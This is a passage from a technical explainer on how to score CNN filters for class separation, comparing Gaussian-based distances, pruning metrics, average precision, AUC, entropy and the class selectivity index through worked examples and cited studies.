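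Each of these formulas compares two groups, so a dataset with 20 classes gives every filter 20 one-versus-rest scores. Researchers who want a single ranking of the filters have to combine them. Xu and colleagues keep only each filter's best score. Liu and colleagues average the scores over all classes. Others compare every pair of classes and add up the results.

The choice can matter more than the formula. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes. One filter responds to all dogs and nothing else. Another responds equally to five of the classes and not at all to the other five. The table shows the total variation distances for both filters.

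| Method | Dog detector | Filter for five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Best class | 1 | 0.56 |
| Average over ten one-versus-rest scores | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Average over all 45 pairs of classes | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The dog detector scores 1 for dogs but only 0.11 for each other class. When the target class is "cat", the detector helps only by ruling out the dogs, which are a ninth of the non-cats. Averaging therefore favours filters that divide the classes into large groups. With 1,000 classes, the average for a perfect one-class detector drops to 0.002, while a filter that responds to half of the classes still gets 0.50. The score for the best class is better for finding grandmother-cell filters. But it doesn't measure how well a filter separates the other classes, which a researcher who wants to prune filters needs to know.

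One-versus-rest averages and pairwise scores can also differ. Suppose a filter's mean responses to ten classes are 1, 2, 3, ..., 10, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each class. The filter separates every pair of classes almost perfectly, and even neighbouring classes have a Fisher ratio of 12.5. But for the class with a mean of 5, pooling the other nine classes produces one wide group with a mean of 5.56 and a standard deviation of 3.03, so the one-versus-rest Fisher ratio is only 0.03.

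Adding up all pairs sounds expensive, since 1,000 classes make 499,500 pairs. Gkalelis and Mezaris, in *Fractional Step Discriminant Pruning*, use a shortcut. Their score is the sum, over all pairs of classes, of the squared distance between the classes' mean feature maps. For one response per image and m classes with means μ₁ to μₘ, the sum can be rewritten as

Σ (μₚ − μ_q)² over all pairs = m × Σ (μₚ − μ̄)² over all classes

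where μ̄ is the average of the class means. A program then has to go through the classes only once.

The formula contains no variances, so it can give the same score to a filter with tightly grouped responses and one whose responses overlap almost completely. It also depends on scale, since doubling a filter's output quadruples its score. Gkalelis and Mezaris found that removing many filters by this score alone can hurt accuracy on a difficult dataset, because some low-scoring filters still carry important information about the classes. They therefore use it for only a limited share of the layer's filters, typically 10%, and choose the others by a criterion that ignores the class labels.

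Averaging over pairs of classes can make the three Bhattacharyya-type distances rank filters differently. Suppose one filter has JM values of 1.9 and 0.1 for two pairs of classes, and another has 1.2 for both. The second filter has the higher average JM, at 1.2 against 1.0. The corresponding Bhattacharyya distances are 3.00 and 0.05 for the first filter and 0.92 for both pairs for the second, so the first filter has the higher average B, at 1.52 against 0.92. The three distances rank filters the same way on any single pair, but an average over pairs also depends on the size of the gaps between values, which differs from one distance to another.

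Levin and Singer describe each filter by its list of JM values for all pairs of classes, rather than by a single number, and use these lists to find filters that do similar work. For ImageNet, they keep only 100 of the 1,000 classes in each layer, which leaves 4,950 pairs. They choose the classes with the highest one-versus-rest JM, averaged over the layer's filters. The lists therefore omit the classes that the layer separates worst, including any that only one or two filters can detect.

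A filter's score also depends on how finely the labels divide the images. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader groups, and Liu, Wentzlaff and Kung tested which labels to use when pruning 45% of the filters in a 164-layer network in *Class-Discriminative CNN Compression*. Accuracy after retraining was highest when they scored the first half of the layers with the 20 groups and the second half with the 100 classes. Accuracy was lower when they reversed this order or used either set of labels throughout. This fits the common view that early layers detect general features and later ones detect more specific objects.

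### A comparison of six metrics

Liu and colleagues (2020) compared a broad group of class-separation metrics for pruning to find out which works best in practice, and they describe their study as the first to do so. Earlier pruning papers had each proposed one metric without testing it against the others.

They compared six formulas. Four appear above: the absolute signal-to-noise ratio, the Fisher ratio, the t statistic and symmetric divergence. The other two work on whole feature maps instead of single numbers. Discriminant information measures how much of the total variation between maps comes from differences between classes. Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar maps are within a group with how similar they are across groups.

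The test used two networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-38 on CIFAR-100. For each metric, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the filters in every layer in one step. They measured accuracy immediately and again after 150 more rounds of training, with the same settings for every metric. As a baseline, they removed filters at random.

Nearly every metric beat random removal at nearly every pruning rate, and symmetric divergence did best overall. Before retraining, pruning with it gave accuracy 5.5 percentage points higher than discriminant information with 40% of the filters removed on CIFAR-10, and 8 points higher than maximum mean discrepancy with 30% removed on CIFAR-100. Retraining let the remaining filters adapt, which removed most of the difference between the metrics. The lead over maximum mean discrepancy on CIFAR-100, for example, shrank to about half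 a point.

Symmetric divergence is also quick to compute. On the first layer of VGG-16, where each feature map measures 224 × 224, it was about 4,000 times faster than discriminant information, which requires inverting a large matrix.

The winner is the formula that ranked filter B above filter A, which may seem odd. It may have won because Liu and colleagues calculate each mean and variance over every position in every feature map, rather than pooling each map into one response. Suppose a filter's map has 100 positions, and the filter responds to each dog with 6 at four positions and zero elsewhere. It responds in the same way to one in ten of the other images and not at all to the rest. Taking the maximum of each map makes this filter an excellent dog detector, with a total variation distance of 0.90.

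Across all positions, however, the mean is only 0.24 for dogs and 0.024 for the others, because nearly all values are zero. The variances are 1.38 and 0.14. The Fisher ratio is only 0.03, while symmetric divergence is 3.89, almost entirely because of the difference in variance. If many filters respond in just a few places, symmetric divergence can detect a difference that barely affects the formulas based on means. In that case, its win is weak evidence about which formula to use on pooled responses. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation or repeat the comparison with pooling.

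The study also covers only two networks and very small images, and it doesn't report the spread between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the half-point lead is luck. It didn't test the GCM or any Bhattacharyya-type distance. Maximum mean discrepancy may have been at a disadvantage because its similarity function had a fixed width of 1. At that width, two maps at a distance of 5 count as almost completely dissimilar, and maps with hundreds of positions can be further apart than that. Accuracy after pruning is also only an indirect test of how well a formula measures separation, since a filter can separate a class well and still be dispensable.

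*Class-Discriminative CNN Compression* repeats the comparison with the same networks, pruning rates and margins, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation. The Princeton group soon looked for better formulas than symmetric divergence. In *Evolving Transferable Neural Pruning Functions*, Liu, Kung and Wentzlaff (2021) call hand-made metrics "usually sub-optimal" and use a program to search for alternatives. The search started from ten known formulas, including all six from the earlier study, and combined their parts at random. It kept the combinations that gave the highest accuracy after pruning and retraining two small networks. According to the paper, the resulting formulas outperformed the best published pruning results on three larger datasets. Because the search rewarded only accuracy, the new formulas need not measure class separation.

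### Swapping the distance in CoSeP

In a more recent test with repeated runs, Levin and Singer replaced the Jeffries-Matusita distance in their pruning method with the Hellinger distance and then with the Wasserstein distance, leaving everything else unchanged. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one group's responses would have to shift to match the other group's distribution. For two normal curves, a common version is √((m₀ − m₁)² + (σ₀ − σ₁)²), which gives 3.04 for filter A and 2 for filter B. Unlike the other formulas, it doubles when a filter's output doubles.

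The table shows the accuracy after pruning in per cent, as the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

| Network and dataset | Jeffries-Matusita | Hellinger | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.92 ± 0.07 | 93.86 ± 0.10 | 93.80 ± 0.12 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.82 ± 0.09 | 93.76 ± 0.11 | 93.72 ± 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.98 ± 0.11 | 76.87 ± 0.08 | 76.81 ± 0.10 |

Jeffries-Matusita leads by 0.06 to 0.17 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, a lead of 0.06 points amounts to six images.

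These differences are about as large as the spread between runs. An average of five runs is more reliable than a single run, so each difference should be compared with its standard error, which is between 0.05 and 0.07 points here. With five runs on each side, a lead has to be about 2.3 times its standard error to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Five of the six leads are less than twice their standard error, and only the lead over Wasserstein on ImageNet is significant, at 2.6 times. With six comparisons, chance alone could produce a lead that large up to one time in five.

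Some evidence favours Jeffries-Matusita, which came first on all three networks and left slightly less computation in each pruned network. But it was the method's default, and Levin and Singer appear to have tuned the other settings with it in place. Even if the advantage is real, it is tiny, whereas removing filters at random, at the same rate in each layer, scored 2.0 to 2.4 points lower than the full method.

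JM is 2H², where H is the Hellinger distance, so both distances rank the filters identically for every pair of classes. Switching between them changes only the spacing between the values in each filter's list. That can affect which filters the method groups together, but we can't use the comparison to tell which formula is better at identifying a good dog detector. The Wasserstein distance can change the ranking, and it still came within 0.17 points.

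Gkalelis and Mezaris report similar results. They removed 40% of the filters from three networks trained on CIFAR-10, using two methods. In one, they chose all the filters to remove by their class-separation score. In the other, they chose a quarter of them by that score and the rest by a criterion that ignores class labels. The final accuracies differed by 0.03 to 0.08 points. When the network trains further during or after pruning, the choice of formula has little effect on its accuracy. The choice matters far more to someone who wants to know what a particular filter detects, because further training can't correct a wrong ranking of two filters.

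## How far can the Gaussian assumption be trusted?

The GCM and the seven related formulas give a score whatever the shape of the distribution, because any list of responses has a mean and a standard deviation. But if the responses aren't normally distributed, the error calculated from the fitted normal curves can be far from the filter's actual error.

### Why responses depart from a normal curve

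The ReLU is the most obvious cause of non-Gaussian responses, because it turns every negative number into zero. In the network that Agrawal and colleagues measured, the share of positive entries in the feature maps fell from 87.5% in the first layer to about 28% in the fifth. If a fifth-layer filter's sums followed a normal curve before the ReLU, with 28% of them above zero, the ReLU would set the other 72% to zero. A normal curve fitted to the result would have about a third of its area below zero, where no response can lie.

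These shares refer to single positions in a map. After maximum pooling, a response is zero only if all 36 positions in the fifth-layer map are zero. That would happen in roughly one map in 100,000 if the positions were independent, but it must be far more common, because a filter that detects wheels is likely to respond with zero everywhere in an image without wheels. *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports such dependence between positions in the second layer of AlexNet, the 2012 network on which CaffeNet is modelled.

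Maximum pooling also skews the distribution, because one unusually high value is enough to raise the maximum, while a low maximum requires every value to be low. For example, the largest of 36 independent draws from a standard normal distribution has a median of 2.07, with the 5th percentile 0.67 below the median and the 95th percentile 0.91 above it. The skew is stronger if the individual values already have a long upper tail.

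A third cause is that the rest mixes different classes. Suppose a dataset has 20 equally common classes, and a filter responds to dogs with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. It responds to 18 of the other classes with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and to horses with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1. The horses raise the standard deviation of the rest to 4.28, so the fitted curve for the rest is very wide and Q is 0.34. But at the same threshold, 4, the filter misses only 2% of the dogs and wrongly accepts only the horses, which are 5% of the rest. The actual error is 0.08, so in this case the Gaussian assumption makes a good filter look mediocre.

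Averaging a feature map instead of taking its maximum brings the responses closer to a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values is nearly normal even if the individual values aren't. The average is also above zero whenever at least one position has a positive response. But neighbouring positions cover overlapping patches of the image, so averaging 36 positions has less effect than averaging 36 independent values. Averaging doesn't help when the filter's response is zero across the whole image, and it doesn't separate the classes grouped together as "the rest".

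### A filter that is silent on most images

Filter C, another invented example, fires on 40% of dog images and on 2% of all other images. Its response is close to 10, with a deviation of 1, when it fires, and zero otherwise. A filter for floppy ears might behave like this, since many dogs have pointed ears or face away from the camera.

The mean is 4 for dogs and 0.2 for the rest, with standard deviations of 4.94 and 1.41. The threshold is therefore 2.1, and the formula gives a false-negative rate of 0.35 and a false-positive rate of 0.09. Q is 0.44, an apparent separation of 0.56.

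Labelling an image a dog whenever the filter fires misses the 60% of dogs on which it does not fire and accepts 2% of the other images, so the real error, the sum of these two rates, is 0.62. No other rule could do better, because when the filter fires, the strength of its response has the same distribution for both groups. The true total variation distance is therefore 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

The fitted curve for dogs peaks at 4, a response that filter C never gives, and 21% of the area under the curve lies below zero. About 65% of the area is above the threshold, but only 40% of the responses to dogs are.

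A better threshold doesn't solve the problem. The exact total variation distance between the two fitted curves is 0.64, which is even further from the true separation. *Visual Recognition Using Directional Distribution Distance* (2015), which also found feature values that don't follow a normal curve, sets the threshold where the two fitted error rates are equal. For filter C, this gives a separation of 0.45, which is closer but still too high. Treating the zeros as a separate category and fitting curves only to the positive responses works better. Filter C's overlap is then 0.60 from the zeros and 0.02 from the positive responses, which add up to the correct total of 0.62.

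### What researchers have measured

Xu and colleagues write that they verified the GCM by applying Gaussian tests to filter responses from PASCAL VOC. The main text doesn't name the tests or give their results, so readers can't tell how many filters passed. They also describe most filters as acting like on/off switches. If a filter is sometimes on and sometimes off for the same class, the distribution of its responses has two peaks, which a single normal curve can't represent.

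Direct evidence from image networks mostly counts against the Gaussian assumption. In *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, Chapman and Farvardin (2024) fitted five distributions to the activations of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on four image datasets. After the first layer, the Gaussian fitted very poorly. The gamma and Weibull distributions, which are skewed and start at zero, fitted best. The upper tail generally grew longer with depth, although on the two easier datasets it shortened again in the last layer.

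Chapman and Farvardin also found that removing the highest activations destroyed the network's accuracy, while removing low ones did little harm. The useful information was therefore in the tail, the part of the distribution that a normal curve describes worst. But they pooled the activations of all classes, and a mixture of classes can have a long tail even if each class is normally distributed.

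*Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)* (2019) looks at one class at a time, in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. It describes the distributions as "not typically normal". One unit gave a wide range of values for one digit class and values very close to zero for four others.

Real networks also contain filters that resemble filter C. *Explaining Model Overfitting in CNNs via GMM Clustering* (Dou, Mu and colleagues, 2024) grouped each filter's feature maps by similarity. For some filters, most of the maps lay close to zero and a few lay far away. On CIFAR-10, the paper counted 12 such filters in a well-trained AlexNet and 55 in an overfitted one, which had begun to memorise its training images.

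Whether a filter fires at all evidently matters. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced every positive entry in the fifth-layer maps with 1, the mean average precision for object classification fell only from 65.6 to 60.8, so most of the information was in which filters fired and where. A mean and standard deviation don't show how often a filter outputs zero.

*Filtered Batch Normalization* (2020) reports that in the last three layers of VGG-16, which are not convolutional, some activations lie 140 standard deviations from the mean. This would practically never happen with a normal distribution. The paper maintains that the activations are Gaussian apart from such outliers, but it checks this for only one filter in the last convolutional layer.

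Outliers can distort a score even when they are correct detections. Suppose we measure filter A on 20 dogs and get its usual mean of 6 and deviation of 2. Adding one dog with a response of 40 raises the mean to 7.6 and the deviation to 7.5, so Q rises from 0.385 to 0.44, which is a worse score.

In the first layer, the distributions are far from normal even before the ReLU. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2026) tests the outputs of AlexNet's 64 first-layer filters on satellite images and everyday photographs. For most filters, the best-fitting curve had tails that fall off more slowly than those of an exponential, and therefore much more slowly than those of a normal curve. This is expected of an edge detector, since most patches of a photograph are fairly smooth and a few contain a strong edge.

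The study's flexible family of symmetrical curves fitted the edge filters' responses well. Other filters more often produced distributions that were lopsided or had several peaks, and the study had already excluded the most skewed filters. But it measured responses at single positions, without pooling, and combined all images without separating them by class, so its results don't apply directly to the pooled responses of a deep layer.

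Evidence for the assumption comes from language models. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded how the units of a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters respond to texts on one topic at a time. On four of five datasets, more than 99% of the units had responses within a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.1 from a normal curve, and on the fifth, 91% did. This shows that class-conditional responses can be close to normal, but it is weak support for using normal curves on rectified image filters, because the Llama units can take negative values, which a ReLU would set to zero.

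### Why a ranking can survive a wrong curve

The filters can be ranked correctly even if the curve is wrong. The table shows four versions of filter C that all respond to 2% of the non-dog images and differ only in how many of the dogs they respond to.

| Share of dogs on which the filter fires | Apparent separation (1 − Q) | True separation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.38 |
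| 60% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The Gaussian assumption makes every filter's score too high, but the ranking is still correct. The filters' responses follow the same kind of distribution, so the assumption raises all their scores.

The Gaussian assumption can rank filters in the wrong order when a layer contains filters of different kinds. A filter with normal responses, equal standard deviations in both groups and means 1.35 standard deviations apart has an apparent separation of 0.50, which is also its true separation. The original filter C appears better, at 0.56, but its true separation is only 0.38.

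How often this happens depends on the mix of filters. In the 2026 version of the CoSeP paper, Levin and Singer calculated the Jeffries-Matusita distances once from normal curves and once from histograms, keeping the other settings the same. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.97 for VGG-16 and 0.94 for ResNet-56, where 1 would mean identical orders.

They also compared which filters the pruning method kept. The overlap, measured as the number of filters in both sets divided by the number in either, was 81.5% for VGG-16 and 73.6% for ResNet-56. If the two sets are the same size, about 90% of the filters in one set are also in the other for VGG-16, and about 85% for ResNet-56. For VGG-16, the overlap fell from 85.7% in the early layers to 78.6% in the late ones, where researchers usually look for class detectors.

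The paper's appendix shows the responses of three filters, one each from an early, a middle and a late layer. The middle and late examples clearly depart from a normal curve, but the two ways of calculating the distance still give similar values. Levin and Singer therefore present the normal curve as a quick way to estimate separation and don't claim that the responses are Gaussian.

Levin and Singer's test was easier than a test of the GCM would be. They average each feature map, which makes the responses closer to normal, whereas Xu and colleagues take the maximum. Levin and Singer also compare pairs of single classes, so neither group is a mixture. CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes and very small images, so results on it provide little evidence of how the curves would perform on ImageNet.

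The correlation of 0.97 also appears to be computed over the filters of all layers together. If late layers separate the classes better than early ones under both calculations, that difference alone raises the correlation. Pruning depends on how filters rank within each layer, and the two calculations could agree less well on that. The overlap of the retained sets also depends on more than the scores, because the method groups similar filters and then keeps the one with the largest weights in each group.

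### The effect of having few images

Even if the curve has the right shape, a score based on a few images is uncertain. For filter A, if there are so many other images that only the number of dog images, N₀, matters, the standard error of Q is about 0.35 / √N₀. This is 0.08 with 20 dog images, 0.035 with 100 and 0.011 with 1,000. With 20, a filter whose true Q is 0.385 could easily score anywhere between 0.23 and 0.54.

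Fitting a curve reduces this uncertainty only a little. Counting the missed dogs at a fixed threshold instead would make the standard error about a fifth larger. A wrong curve can cause a larger error. It makes filter C's Q too low by 0.18, and collecting more images doesn't change that.

Picking the best of many filters favours those that score well by chance, and picking a filter's best class has the same problem. If none of the 256 filters in a layer carries any information about a class with 20 images, and their chance errors are independent, the lowest Q will typically be about 0.75 instead of 1. With 1,000 images, it will be about 0.96. One should therefore score the top filter for a rare class again on new images before drawing conclusions.

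Scoring a good filter takes fewer images than scoring a mediocre one. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows for a related method that total variation distance is easier to estimate when it is large. This fits the formula for Q, since a small change in the mean hardly affects the error when the two curves are far apart.

### Checks a user can run

The simplest check is to apply the threshold to a filter's actual responses, count the errors, and compare the result with the calculated Q. For filter C, the count would give 0.62 instead of 0.44. If the counted and calculated errors agree for the filters at the top of the ranking, the shape of the curve makes little difference for those filters.

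It also helps to look at the share of zeros in each group and a few statistics that describe shape. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from extreme values. The table gives the values for filter C.

| Statistic | Normal curve | Dogs | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros | 0% | 60% | 98% |
| Skewness | 0 | 0.46 | 7.0 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 1.3 | 50 |
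| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the fitted curve | 0 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The modest skewness for dogs wouldn't raise much suspicion by itself, but the other values indicate a problem with the Gaussian assumption. It is better to examine each filter separately, because positive and negative skewness cancel out in an average over many filters.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is especially useful because it limits the error in Q. Each of the two error rates is the share of one group on one side of the threshold, so it can't be off by more than that group's distance from its fitted curve. If both distances are below 0.1, the limit Haider and colleagues use, Q is off by less than 0.2. That bound is too loose for ranking filters with similar scores. The study of AlexNet's first layer generally accepts a fit as good enough in practice only if the distance is below 0.01, which would keep the error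 in Q under 0.02.

The distance itself is more informative than the result of a significance test, because that result also depends on sample size. With hundreds of millions of values, as in the AlexNet study, a test rejects even a curve that fits almost perfectly, while with 20 images it may not reject one that fits badly.

To check for sampling error, one can split the images of each class at random into two halves, score every filter on both and compare the rankings. If a filter ranks near the top in one half and in the middle in the other, there are too few images to rank it reliably. This test can't detect a poor Gaussian fit, because the responses in both halves have the same shape and give the same wrong score. To check the fit, one can recalculate the scores from histograms, as Levin and Singer did, and compare the new ranking with the Gaussian one within each layer.

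## How can a filter be scored without fitting a curve?

A program that has recorded a filter's response to every image doesn't need a fitted curve. It can sort the images by response, count the labels above a threshold, compare the class means, or calculate a lower bound on the total variation distance. None of these methods assumes that the responses follow a Gaussian distribution, but some use even less of the data than the Gaussian formulas do.

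### Average precision

To calculate average precision (AP), the program sorts all images from the highest response to the lowest. At each image of the target class, it computes the precision, which is the share of images ranked that high or higher that belong to the class. AP is the mean of these values:

AP = (1/N₀) Σ k / r(k), summed over k = 1 to N₀

Here N₀ is the number of images in the class and r(k) is the rank of the kth one. If four of ten images are dogs and they rank 1, 2, 4 and 8, the precisions at those ranks are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/8, so AP is 0.81. A perfect ranking scores 1, while an uninformative filter scores roughly the base rate, the share of all images that belong to the class.

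Agrawal and colleagues calculated the AP of all 256 fifth-layer filters for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, using the filters' responses to labelled objects. For each class, they plotted the five best filters' precision against recall, the share of the class found so far. A grandmother-cell filter's precision would stay high until recall was nearly complete, but for most classes precision dropped sharply even at modest recall. The researchers found filters resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, and concluded that the network recognises most classes by combining many filters.

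They judged this from the curves and set no minimum AP for a detector. A single minimum for all classes would have been misleading, because more than a third of the labelled objects in the 2007 edition's training images are people and about 3% are bicycles. A filter that responds at random would have an AP of more than 0.33 for "person" but about 0.03 for "bicycle". The plots include a line for a random filter so that readers can account for this difference.

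### The area under the ROC curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of the class that a filter detects against its false-positive rate at every threshold. In the first section's table of 100 dogs and 900 other images, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 to 1 raises the share of dogs detected from 0.50 to 0.80 to 0.95, and the false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0.15 to 0.40. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88.

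The area has a simple meaning. It is the probability that a random image of the class gets a higher response than a random image of anything else, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = (number of pairs in which the class image is higher + ½ × number of tied pairs) / (N₀ × N₁)

N₁ is the number of other images. A filter whose responses carry no information about the class has an AUC of 0.5. If the responses in both groups are normally distributed, AUC equals Φ((m₀ − m₁) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²)), which is 0.885 for filter A.

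AP gives more weight than AUC to the top of the ranking. If the four dogs in the ten-image example move from places 1, 2, 4 and 8 to places 1, 2, 3 and 10, AP rises from 0.81 to 0.85 because dogs now fill the first three places. AUC falls from 0.79 to 0.75 because the last dog now ranks below every other image.

Both scores depend only on the order of the responses, so doubling a filter's output changes neither. A single extreme response also has little effect. In a sample of 20 dogs, the dog with a response of 40 that worsened filter A's Gaussian error would raise the AUC from 0.885 to 0.890.

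AUC also has weaknesses. Filter B responds to dogs with the same mean as to other objects but with a wider spread, and its AUC is 0.5 even though the total variation distance is 0.48. If a class suppresses a filter, the AUC falls below 0.5. Taking the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC corrects for suppression but still gives filter B a score of 0.5.

### Searching for a filter's best label

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) uses AUC to label each filter in words. Its method, INVERT, calculates a filter's AUC for every available class and chooses the class with the highest score. It can also combine classes with AND, OR and NOT, so a filter's label might be "dog OR llama". *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates such labelling methods, notes that INVERT needs labelled images but no segmentation masks, which mark each object's pixels.

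The researchers tested INVERT on the output units of trained networks, where the correct label is known. It identified the correct ImageNet class for 73.2% of the units in ResNet-18, 82.2% in GoogleNet and 86.9% in DenseNet-161. Network Dissection, an older method that compares feature maps with object masks, was correct for only 19% to 20%. The test put the older method at a disadvantage, because the output units produce a single number rather than a map and the masks were rectangles made from bounding boxes. On two networks that produce maps, the results were much closer, with a tie at 95.24% on one and 98.77% against 95.06% on the other.

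Even INVERT assigned the wrong class to more than a quarter of ResNet-18's output units, although each was trained to detect one class. Filters in the middle of a network aren't trained to detect a particular class, so their best labels are probably less certain.

The labels also depend on which classes are available, because INVERT picks the best match among them. It first labelled one ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon". When the researchers added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

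A label's AUC also trades off against its breadth. For another ResNet-18 unit, the label "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" has an AUC of 0.96 but covers only 0.3% of the images. Users can prevent such narrow labels by setting a minimum share of images that a label must cover. With a minimum of 1%, the best label found for this unit was a broader combination of vehicle types with an AUC of 0.82.

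INVERT reports a p-value for each label using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to have higher values than another and is equivalent to testing the AUC. For a class with 50 images among 50,000, an AUC of 0.58 is significant at the 0.05 level. But across 1,000 such classes, the highest AUC for a filter with no information would typically be about 0.63, so the p-value for the best label should be corrected for the number of labels tested.

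The formula printed in the paper counts a tie as zero instead of half, which matters when a ReLU produces many exact zeros. Filter C, which fires on 40% of dogs and 2% of other images, has an AUC of 0.69 when ties count as half. The printed formula would give it 0.40, wrongly suggesting that it responds less to dogs than to other images.

### When the base rate matters

At the midpoint threshold, filter A misses 22.7% of dogs and wrongly accepts 15.9% of other images. If dogs make up 5% of 10,000 images, the filter detects about 387 of the 500 dogs but accepts about 1,508 of the 9,500 other images, so only 20% of the images above the threshold show dogs.

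The table shows how this share and AP change with the base rate. It also includes filter D, an invented filter that fires on half of all dogs and nothing else.

| Share of dogs among all images | Filter A: share of dogs above the threshold | Filter A: AP | Filter D: AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.33 | 0.52 |

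Both filters are the same in every row, with an AUC of 0.885 and a total variation distance of 0.615 for filter A, and 0.75 and 0.50 for filter D. Filter A has the higher AP when dogs are common, but filter D has the higher AP when they are rare. When most images are not dogs, even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than detections, so a filter that never gives false alarms has the advantage.

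A score should depend on the base rate if it is meant to measure how reliable a filter's detections will be in a particular collection. Someone searching a photo archive for dogs needs to know how many of the results will be wrong, so the test images should contain about the same proportion of dogs as the archive. The score should also depend on the base rate if it is used to judge whether "dog" fairly describes what makes a filter fire in ordinary use.

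A score should not depend on the base rate if it is used to compare filters for different classes or results from different datasets. Whoever assembled a dataset often chose the number of images in each class, which has nothing to do with the filter. AUC, Q and the total variation distance suit such comparisons, as long as the non-target images have a similar mix of classes. To use AP, one can weight the images so that the target class always makes up the same share of the total weight, and report that share with the score.

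### The entropy of the labels above a threshold

A filter's strongest responses can also be scored without choosing a target class first. Agrawal and colleagues set a threshold, collect the class labels of all responses at or above it, and calculate the entropy of the labels:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), summed over all classes c with p(c) above zero

Here p(c) is the share of the collected labels that belong to class c. Entropy measures how mixed the labels are. It is 0 if all of them are "dog", 1 bit if half are "dog" and half "cat", and 4.32 bits if there are 20 equally common labels. Repeating the calculation for different thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it is the filter's score. A lower score means the filter is more selective.

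The paper describes three versions of the score. The first treats every position in the feature map as a separate response and gives it the label of its image. The second does the same but weights each label by the strength of the response. The third uses only the maximum response in each map.

The choice of version can change the result considerably. After further training on PASCAL VOC, the average area for the most selective tenth of fifth-layer filters fell by 1.0% in the first version, 5.8% in the second and 4.9% in the third, where a smaller area means a better score. Other results were more consistent. Selectivity increased from the first layer to the last before and after the extra training, and the researchers considered the effect of that training significant only in the two fully connected layers that follow the convolutions.

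Entropy shows what a filter responds to but not what it misses. A filter that fires on 1% of dogs and nothing else has an entropy of 0, the best possible value, at every threshold it reaches, although its total variation distance for dogs is only 0.01. A filter that fires on everything except dogs has an entropy of 4.25 bits, close to the maximum, because the labels are an even mix of the other 19 classes.

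The area also depends on how the thresholds are spaced. If they are spaced by raw response value, doubling a filter's output doubles the width of the curve and therefore its area. Thresholds set at fixed percentages of the ranking, such as the top 1%, 2% and 3% of responses, would avoid this.

Mutual information uses all the responses instead of only those above a threshold. It measures how much knowing the response reduces the uncertainty about the class:

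I = H(class) − H(class given response) = H(response) − H(response given class)

With ten equally common classes, a perfect dog detector provides 0.47 bits of mutual information about the class, and a filter that fires on exactly five of the classes provides 1 bit. To calculate mutual information from real responses, a program must sort them into bins. If there are too many bins for the number of images, the result is too high, for the same reason that raw lists of responses seem to separate the classes perfectly.

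The last term of the formula, the entropy of responses given the class, doesn't measure separation by itself. A filter that always outputs zero has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, but doesn't separate any classes. In *Modeling Information Flow Through Deep Neural Networks*, Chaddad, Pedersoli and colleagues (2017) expect this entropy to be low for objects that a filter is tuned to. They use it as input to another classifier, for example to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

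### What class means hide

The class selectivity index needs only one number per class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, average each feature map to get one response per image, then calculate the filter's mean response to each class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_rest is the mean response to all other classes. After a ReLU, no response is negative, so the index runs from 0, when all class means are equal, to 1, when the filter responds to only one class. It is based on indices that neuroscientists use for brain cells.

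The index doesn't change when a filter's output doubles, but it doesn't account for how much responses vary within a class. Filter E, another invented example, gives a response of 10 on 10% of the images in one class and on 1% of all other images, and zero otherwise. Its mean responses are 1 and 0.1, so its selectivity is 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82. Yet its response is zero on 90% of the images in the class, and its total variation distance is only 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

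| Score | Filter A | Filter A with deviations of 0.3 | Filter E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| AUC | 0.885 | 1.00 | 0.545 |
| AP at a base rate of 5% | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Total variation distance | 0.615 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The middle column keeps filter A's means of 6 and 3 but reduces both standard deviations to 0.3. This makes the filter an almost perfect detector, but its selectivity index stays at 0.33, far below filter E's.

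For a filter that is either off or on at a fixed strength, the index depends on the ratio between two firing rates, while the total variation distance depends on the difference between them. Firing rates of 100% and 10% give an index of 0.82, as do 10% and 1%, or 1% and 0.1%. The total variation distances for these three pairs are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.009.

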